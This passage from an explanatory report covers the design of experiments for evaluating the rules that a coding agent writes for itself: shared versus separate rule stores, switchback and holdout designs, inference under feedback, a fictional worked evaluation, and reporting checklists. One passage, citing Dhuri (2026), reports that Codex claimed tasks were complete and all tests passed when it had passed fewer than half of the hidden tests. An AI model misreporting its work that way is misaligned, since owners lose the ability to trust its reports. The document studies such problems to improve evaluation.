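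Sharing data produced a precise but wrong estimate. Keeping the data separate produced an estimate that was nearly right on average but noisy, and repeating the experiment would reduce the noise. This estimate was less accurate when the new algorithm received only 20% of users, with an average error of −1.9 points, because the algorithm's models had less data to learn from. A developer who splits an agent's tasks between two stores has the same problem, since each store gets only half the experience. A fork avoids this by giving every task to both branches.

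The weighted method lets both groups learn from all the data. Suppose a share $p$ of the data comes from the new algorithm, and let $P(\text{new} \mid x)$ be the probability that an observation with features $x$ came from it. Each observation gets the weight

$$w_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(\text{new} \mid x)}{p}, \qquad w_{\text{old}}(x) = \frac{1-P(\text{new} \mid x)}{1-p}$$

when the new or the old algorithm learns from it. With users split equally, an observation that has a 30% chance of coming from the new algorithm gets a weight of 0.6 for the new algorithm and 1.4 for the old one. The weighted data then has the same mix of observations as each algorithm would produce on its own, if the probabilities are accurate.

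This method would be hard to use for self-written rules. A writer can't easily give a run a weight of 0.6 when drawing lessons from it, though a program could let each store learn from the run with a probability based on the run's weight for that store. A bigger problem is that runs with the test-suite rule contain test output, so a classifier could often identify which arm they came from. The weights would then be close to 2 and 0, which amounts to keeping separate stores. The method worked well in Si's simulation because the two groups' data was very similar.

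### When sharing picks the wrong winner

Contamination can also reverse the sign of an effect. Li and colleagues studied algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best average so far, so on its own it can get stuck on a bad one. If it shares data with an algorithm that tries more options, it benefits from the other's discoveries without making the failed attempts itself. The greedy algorithm then looks like the better of the two, even though it is worse.

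If an algorithm does worse because it tries too many options, sharing data doesn't reverse the result for the main types of algorithm analyzed.

The test-suite rule in our example resembles the greedy algorithm because it keeps the agent from finding the better method. If both arms share a store, failures in the runs without the rule lead the agent to that method, which then helps both arms. The comparison therefore shows an effect of at most +0.5 points, although the true stream effect is −1.

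Li and colleagues suggest detecting such a reversal by changing the share of traffic that each algorithm receives. If overall performance falls as the seemingly better algorithm gets more traffic, the comparison probably has the wrong sign. A developer could run separate streams in which the agent sees the rule in 20%, 50% or 80% of runs, and check whether the overall pass rate rises with that share.

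### Alternating over time

In a switchback experiment, the whole system alternates between two versions over time, ideally in random order. An agent could have the test-suite rule for 20 runs, go without it for the next 20, and so on. Only one version runs at a time, but earlier periods can still affect later ones. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it after the switch to the other. Conditions can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the rule.

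Switchback designs therefore usually assume that carry-over ends after $k$ runs, so that the outcome of run $t$ depends only on the versions in use from run $t-k$ to run $t$. The analyst can then ignore the first $k$ runs after each switch. That assumption might be reasonable for a messy project folder that the agent soon cleans up, but not for a store that keeps every rule, because a lesson from the first period can affect every later period.

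Restoring the original store at each switch would prevent carry-over through the store. But each period would then be a separate stream of 20 runs, so the experiment would miss anything the agent needs more than 20 runs to learn.

### A theory of inference under feedback

Performativity means that using a model changes the data it later learns from. In the theoretical paper *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (November 2026), Gao, Wen and colleagues work out how uncertainty builds up in such a loop. In each round, a model with parameters $\theta_t$ helps produce $n$ new observations, and training on them gives the next parameters. Let $G(\theta)$ be the parameters that best fit unlimited data produced under $\theta$.

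The estimate $\hat{\theta}_{t+1}$ has two sources of error. The new data is a random sample, and the model that produced it already contained errors from earlier rounds. The main result is that, for large $n$, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the value that unlimited data would have given. With a single parameter, its variance is $V_{t+1}/n$, where

$$V_{t+1} = g_t^2\,V_t + \Sigma_t, \qquad V_0 = 0$$

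Here $\Sigma_t$ comes from sampling in the current round, and $g_t$, the slope of $G$ at $\theta_t$, measures the strength of the feedback. If $g$ and $\Sigma$ stay constant and $g$ is between −1 and 1, $V$ approaches $\Sigma/(1-g^2)$. When $g$ is 0.57, the standard error is 22% larger than it would be without inherited error.

In a simulation with feedback of about this strength, 95% intervals calculated without inherited error contained the true value only 88.8% of the time. Including that error raised coverage to 94.7%. Gao and colleagues tested a program that learns whether to send questions to a language model's fast or slow mode. The feedback there was weak, so the correction made almost no difference to coverage (94.71% and 94.74%).

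The simulation also shows that a precise first-round estimate can be a poor guide to the long run. Under strong feedback, an interval from the first round contained the value it was estimating 95% of the time, but contained the value at which the loop would settle only 4% of the time. This settling point is called performatively stable, but it isn't necessarily the best outcome. For example, a store could be stable even if it contained a rule that stops the agent from trying a better method.

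The theory makes several assumptions:

- Each round has many fresh, independent observations, and the number of rounds is fixed as the sample grows.
- The training loss is smooth and strongly convex, so it has a single minimum.
- The data changes smoothly, and by a limited amount, when the parameters change.
- For the loop to settle at one stable point, the feedback must also be weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss.

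A store of text rules violates most of these assumptions. The writer adds a whole sentence or none, so there is no slope to estimate, and a single run can change the store. Comparing forked and replicated streams doesn't require them. If the streams are independent, the spread between them includes the errors each one carried over from its earlier runs.

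## What does a sound evaluation look like from start to finish?

This section uses a fictional coding agent that has written itself eight rules and loads all of them in every run. Its owner has to decide which rules to keep and whether the agent should continue writing new ones. The results are also made up, but a real owner would need the same calculations.

### Deciding in advance what would settle the question

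The two decisions need different estimands. Which rules to keep depends on each rule's exposure effect over the owner's usual mix of tasks, which is also the store effect because the agent always loads every rule. Whether to leave self-writing on depends on the writing effect, starting from the store as it will be after the clean-up.

Before any runs, the owner writes down how the results will settle each rule:

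- Keep the rule if the whole interval for its effect is above zero.
- Delete it if the interval reaches zero or below and its upper end is under 5 points, the smallest gain the owner would mind losing.
- Otherwise, call the rule undecided.

One rule forbids the agent from running a migration (a command that changes a database's structure) on a shared database. The owner will keep this rule regardless of its effect on the pass rate, because its purpose is to prevent damage.

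The owner saves this plan and the analysis code in a dated file, because an owner who chooses the setup after seeing results could reach almost any conclusion. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated tests of whether an irrelevant number sways language models, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices. The results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies.

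### Outcomes the agent can't set

The main outcome is whether a patch passes hidden tests, which the owner writes before the first run and stores where the agent can't read them. For *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) wrote a 278-word rules file and gave it to four coding agents. Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file, 67.7% with it and 100% with a neutral file of the same length. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden ones. Its own tests had passed, so an owner who relied on them would have missed the problem.

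Hidden tests also reflect their author's reading of the task. Two rules in Dhuri's file conflicted: one required an extra safeguard, and the other required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex followed the first, but the tests required behavior consistent with the second. Our owner should therefore read a sample of failed patches without knowing which rules were on.

A run that never finishes counts as a failure, because dropping unfinished runs would make any rule that uses up the agent's time look better than it is. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of task and configuration finished in some repeats but not in others.

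### Snapshot, log and overlap

The owner saves a snapshot of the store and has the program log the following for every run:

- the task and the snapshot
- the random draw for each rule and its probability
- the rules that actually reached the prompt
- the model that answered
- the hidden-test result

The model needs its own entry because the agent may not run the one its owner requested. Dhuri had registered a particular model for Codex but started the program without specifying it, so Codex used its default. On 62 occasions, Gemini CLI, another of the four agents, recorded two different model names within the same step.

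The owner's old logs fail the overlap check because the agent always loads every rule. The frozen test creates overlap by showing each rule with probability 1/2 and otherwise replacing it with neutral text of the same length. Before looking at any outcomes, the owner checks that each rule appeared in about half of the prompts, for both easy and hard tasks, and that each pair of rules appeared together in about a quarter.

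### The first 3,000 runs

The agent attempts 300 tasks ten times each, with a new draw for every rule before each run. Repeats are necessary because outcomes change by chance. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) reran the same condition and found that 6 of 70 outcomes flipped.

The program balances the draws so that each rule is present in exactly 1,500 runs. The agent passes 1,860 of the 3,000 runs.

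| Rule | Passed with rule | Passed without | Difference in points | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild generated files after editing a template | 975 (65.0%) | 885 (59.0%) | +6.0 | 1.2 to 10.8 |
| Run the full test suite before submitting | 969 (64.6%) | 891 (59.4%) | +5.2 | 0.4 to 10.0 |
| Write a failing test before fixing a bug | 954 (63.6%) | 906 (60.4%) | +3.2 | −1.6 to 8.0 |
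| Never submit until all tests pass | 951 (63.4%) | 909 (60.6%) | +2.8 | −2.0 to 7.6 |
| Read the changelog before editing | 927 (61.8%) | 933 (62.2%) | −0.4 | −5.2 to 4.4 |
| Never run a migration on a shared database | 924 (61.6%) | 936 (62.4%) | −0.8 | −5.6 to 4.0 |
| Keep every patch under 50 lines | 921 (61.4%) | 939 (62.6%) | −1.2 | −6.0 to 3.6 |
| If a fix fails, rewrite the whole function | 882 (58.8%) | 978 (65.2%) | −6.4 | −11.2 to −1.6 |

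For the test-suite rule, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.646 \times 0.354}{1500} + \frac{0.594 \times 0.406}{1500}} = 0.0177$$

or 1.77 points. With eight comparisons, the owner divides the 5% error rate by eight, so each interval extends 2.73 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96, which comes to 4.8 points. The chance that any of the eight intervals misses the true effect is then at most about 5%.

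This protection lowers the chance of detecting a 5-point effect from about 80% to 54%. Getting back to 80% would take about 4,800 runs.

Under the plan, the owner deletes the rules about the changelog and patch length. The template and test-suite rules look helpful and the rewriting rule looks harmful, so the owner tests them again. The rule about writing a failing test first is undecided.

### The two rules about testing

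"Never submit until all tests pass" would also be undecided, but it closely resembles the test-suite rule. The owner noticed this beforehand and planned to judge the instruction by its effect when the test-suite rule is present. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual analysis of a factorial trial averages a factor's effect over runs with and without the other factor, which is often not the effect anyone wants. It also advises against using a test of the interaction to choose the analysis, because that can introduce bias.

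| | All-tests-pass rule absent | All-tests-pass rule present |
|---|---|---|
| Test-suite rule absent | 417 of 750 (55.6%) | 474 of 750 (63.2%) |
| Test-suite rule present | 492 of 750 (65.6%) | 477 of 750 (63.6%) |

On its own, the test-suite rule raises the pass rate by 10.0 points, and the other rule raises it by 7.6. When the test-suite rule is already present, adding the other rule changes the pass rate by −2.0 points, with a corrected interval of −8.8 to 4.8. The upper end is under 5 points, so the owner deletes the other rule. The interaction is −9.6 points (95% interval −16.5 to −2.7), which supports treating the two rules as duplicates.

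### Confirmation on fresh tasks

The rules that stood out among the eight probably did so partly by luck, so the owner runs a second frozen test on 300 new tasks, again ten times each. With three rules deleted and the migration rule always on, the program randomizes only the other four. The intervals now correct for four comparisons.

| Rule | First test | Second test | Corrected interval, second test | Decision |
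|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test suite | +5.2 | +7.2 | 2.8 to 11.6 | Keep |
| Rebuild generated files | +6.0 | +4.8 | 0.4 to 9.2 | Keep |
| Failing test first | +3.2 | +2.4 | −2.0 to 6.8 | Undecided |
| Rewrite the whole function | −6.4 | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 | Delete |

Three of the four estimates moved closer to zero, as expected from the winner's curse. The test-suite rule's effect grew, probably because its duplicate was no longer there to produce the same behavior.

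The pooled data from both experiments give an estimated effect of 2.8 points for writing a failing test first, with an interval of −0.6 to 6.2 after correcting for the original eight comparisons. If the true effect is 3 points, a new experiment would need about 8,200 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The owner keeps the rule in the store but doesn't count it as proven.

### Should the agent go on writing rules?

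The owner forks the cleaned-up store 14 times. Each fork has one branch with writing on and one with writing off, and both get the same 180 new tasks in the same order. The order differs between forks. That makes 28 streams and 5,040 runs, which matches the earlier estimate for detecting a 3-point difference between streams. The extra passes with writing on, out of 180, are:

+12, +3, +9, −4, +6, +15, +1, +8, −7, +5, +10, +2, −1, +7

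The differences average 4.7 passes, or 2.6 percentage points. Their standard deviation is 3.4 points, so the standard error is 3.4/√14 = 0.9 points. With 14 pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.16 standard errors each way, from 0.6 to 4.6 points. The owner leaves writing on, although the agent did worse with it on in three of the 14 pairs.

This result covers the next 180 tasks for this agent. It doesn't measure how any single rule affects later learning. Measuring that could take more than a hundred streams per arm. The test-suite rule may still be keeping the agent from finding something better, and the owner accepts that risk.

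The full evaluation takes 11,040 runs. Claude Code cost about 78 cents per three-step task in Dhuri's very small projects, and at that price the runs would cost about $8,600. Real projects would probably cost more. Deleting the rewriting rule gains about 50 passes per 1,000 runs, so an owner whose agent does 1,000 runs a year may reasonably decide that the full evaluation isn't worth it.

### A version for a small team

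A small team could use 400 runs, which would cost about $300 at the same price, to test the two rules it most doubts. The team picks 40 tasks on which the agent is prone to the mistakes those rules address, leaving out the tasks that led the agent to write the rules. The agent attempts each task ten times, with each rule randomly turned on or off for each attempt. With a correction for two comparisons, this test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 15 points. An effect that large is plausible on such tasks, even if the average over all tasks is only a point or two.

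The team gives up several claims:

- It can't say how much either rule adds to its overall pass rate unless it also knows how common such tasks are.
- It can't conclude that a rule is useless, because a 10-point effect could easily go unnoticed.
- It learns nothing about the other six rules.
- Without a second test, any large effect it finds is probably an overestimate.
- It can't say whether self-writing should stay on.

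A few streams wouldn't settle the last question, because even four pairs of 180-run streams, or 1,440 runs, would give an interval extending 5.4 points each way if the spread were the same as above. The team would do better to leave rule-writing on and read each new rule before the agent uses it, though this is a judgment rather than a finding.

### Rules that have to stay on in live use

The owner may want to keep measuring after the evaluation by having the program omit each rule from a random 10% of live runs, which is called a standing holdout. Any rule whose absence could cause irreversible damage, such as by deleting data, exposing passwords, spending money or writing to customers, should stay in every run. Here, the owner exempts the migration rule from the holdout.

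Some rules need to be exempt from randomization only in certain runs. The owner might always require the full test suite for payment code but randomize that rule elsewhere. Kahan and colleagues call this a partial factorial design and warn that participants who can't be randomized to a factor must be excluded from that factor's comparison. If the payment runs were included, they would all be in the group with the rule, and any difference between payment code and other code would look like an effect of the rule.

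An exempt rule is always present, so live data can't show whether it prevents accidents, how many tasks it causes to fail, or whether a newer model still needs it. Live data also shows the other rules' effects only when the exempt rule is present.

A sandbox with a mock database can supply some of the missing evidence, but accidents are rare. In the first frozen test, our fictional agent tried to migrate the shared database in 3 of the 1,500 runs without the rule and in none of the 1,500 with it, which could be chance (p = 0.25). If the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 runs, there is a 22% chance of seeing no cases in 1,500. A database permission that blocks the command protects better than a rule. With that permission in place, the owner could safely randomize the rule too.

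### Do agents change too fast for this?

The strongest objection to such a study is that it may be obsolete before it ends. Providers replace their models every few months, and when an agent writes its own rules, its set of stored rules changes every week.

Running the tests is relatively quick. Nakayashiki made about 124,000 model calls in one day for $543, though each was a single question with no tools. Dhuri's agents did real coding work and completed about 800 steps in 14 hours. At that pace, 11,040 runs would take eight days, or less with more machines. Runs within a stream must be done in order, but at 15 minutes each, 180 runs take less than two days. An owner can therefore finish before the next model arrives, though paying to repeat the study for that model is a harder problem.

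People often reply that a standing holdout avoids this because it measures all the time. The table shows how long such a holdout would need to run to have an 80% chance of detecting one rule's effect. The calculation assumes that the agent would otherwise load the rule in every run, that the holdout leaves it out 10% of the time, and that the pass rate starts at 60%. It doesn't correct for testing several rules.

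| True effect of the rule | Live runs needed | At 50 runs a day | At 2,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,100 | 6 weeks | 1 day |
| 5 points | 8,300 | 5.5 months | 4 days |
| 2 points | 52,000 | 2.9 years | 26 days |

A holdout can replace a frozen test at a company with thousands of runs a day. It is slower than a frozen test for a small team, because a frozen test can repeat tasks as often as needed and split them evenly between runs with and without the rule. If retrieval picks the rule in only 5% of runs, the small team would wait nine years to detect a 5-point effect.

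Experience at online platforms supports this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from large platforms, whose experiments typically last between 3 days and 3 months. Because long holdouts are a burden to maintain, platforms usually reserve them for their most important changes. *SQR* (2018), a paper on online experiments, adds that most long holdouts end without anyone learning anything, so a holdout should have a clear objective from the start.

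Sigerson and colleagues note that when a company keeps updating a product, a long experiment measures the effect of the whole sequence of versions. They list isolating the final version's effect as an open question. An agent's holdout has the same problem whenever the model changes. It also misses most of a rule's effect on later learning, because all the runs share a store.

A small team can still use a holdout as an alarm by having the program leave out all the non-exempt rules together in 10% of runs. If the rules jointly add 10 points, the team can confirm this in about six weeks. If the benefit seems to have disappeared after a change of model, the team has reason to run a new frozen test. With a combined benefit of 10 points, the holdout would cause only about 21 extra failures in 2,100 runs.

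The objection therefore holds for small effects in agents that do little work, because the agent will change before anyone can measure the effect. The owner has to decide about those rules on other grounds, such as how much time they take. But a few hundred well-chosen runs can detect large effects in a day or two, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

### What to report

No published standard covers self-written rules, but several cover parts of the problem. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomized trial in medicine should include, and Kahan and colleagues adapt an earlier version to factorial trials. Vaccaro provides a template for registering experiments on AI agents. Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that describes the software around the model. In their test, changing that software moved a model's score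 by 8.5 to 13 points, more than any rule did in our example. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the US standards agency's draft guide to benchmark testing.

The checklist below adapts these items to self-written rules.

| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The decision, the estimand, and whether each effect assumes the other rules are present | Kahan and colleagues |
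| The dated plan and every later departure from it | Hopewell and colleagues |
| Pilot runs, and the prompts and models tried before the plan was final | Vaccaro |
| The model requested, the model that answered, and the dates | Vaccaro; Dhuri |
| Retrieval settings, stored memory, tools, step limits and retries | Zhang and colleagues |
| The full text of every rule and placebo | Hopewell and colleagues |
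| How the program assigned rules, with what probability, and which rules were exempt | Hopewell and colleagues; Kahan and colleagues |
| For each rule, the runs assigned, the runs in which it reached the prompt, and the runs that finished | Hopewell and colleagues; *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* |
| Every effect and planned interaction, with intervals | Kahan and colleagues |
| The number of comparisons, the correction, and the conditions for giving no verdict | Nakayashiki; Dhuri |
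| Damage and near misses in each group | Hopewell and colleagues |

For streams, the report should also give the number of independent streams, the task orders and each stream's result. The closest medical precedent is the cluster trial, which randomizes whole groups of people. Hopewell and colleagues refer to a separate CONSORT extension for these trials.

The item on giving no verdict is easy to neglect. Dhuri's plan ruled out any verdict based on fewer than 20 observations, and four of the nine hypotheses received no verdict because they had only 15 runs per arm. Nakayashiki also registered "unresolved" as a possible result and checked whether each conclusion would hold if all the missing answers had gone against it.
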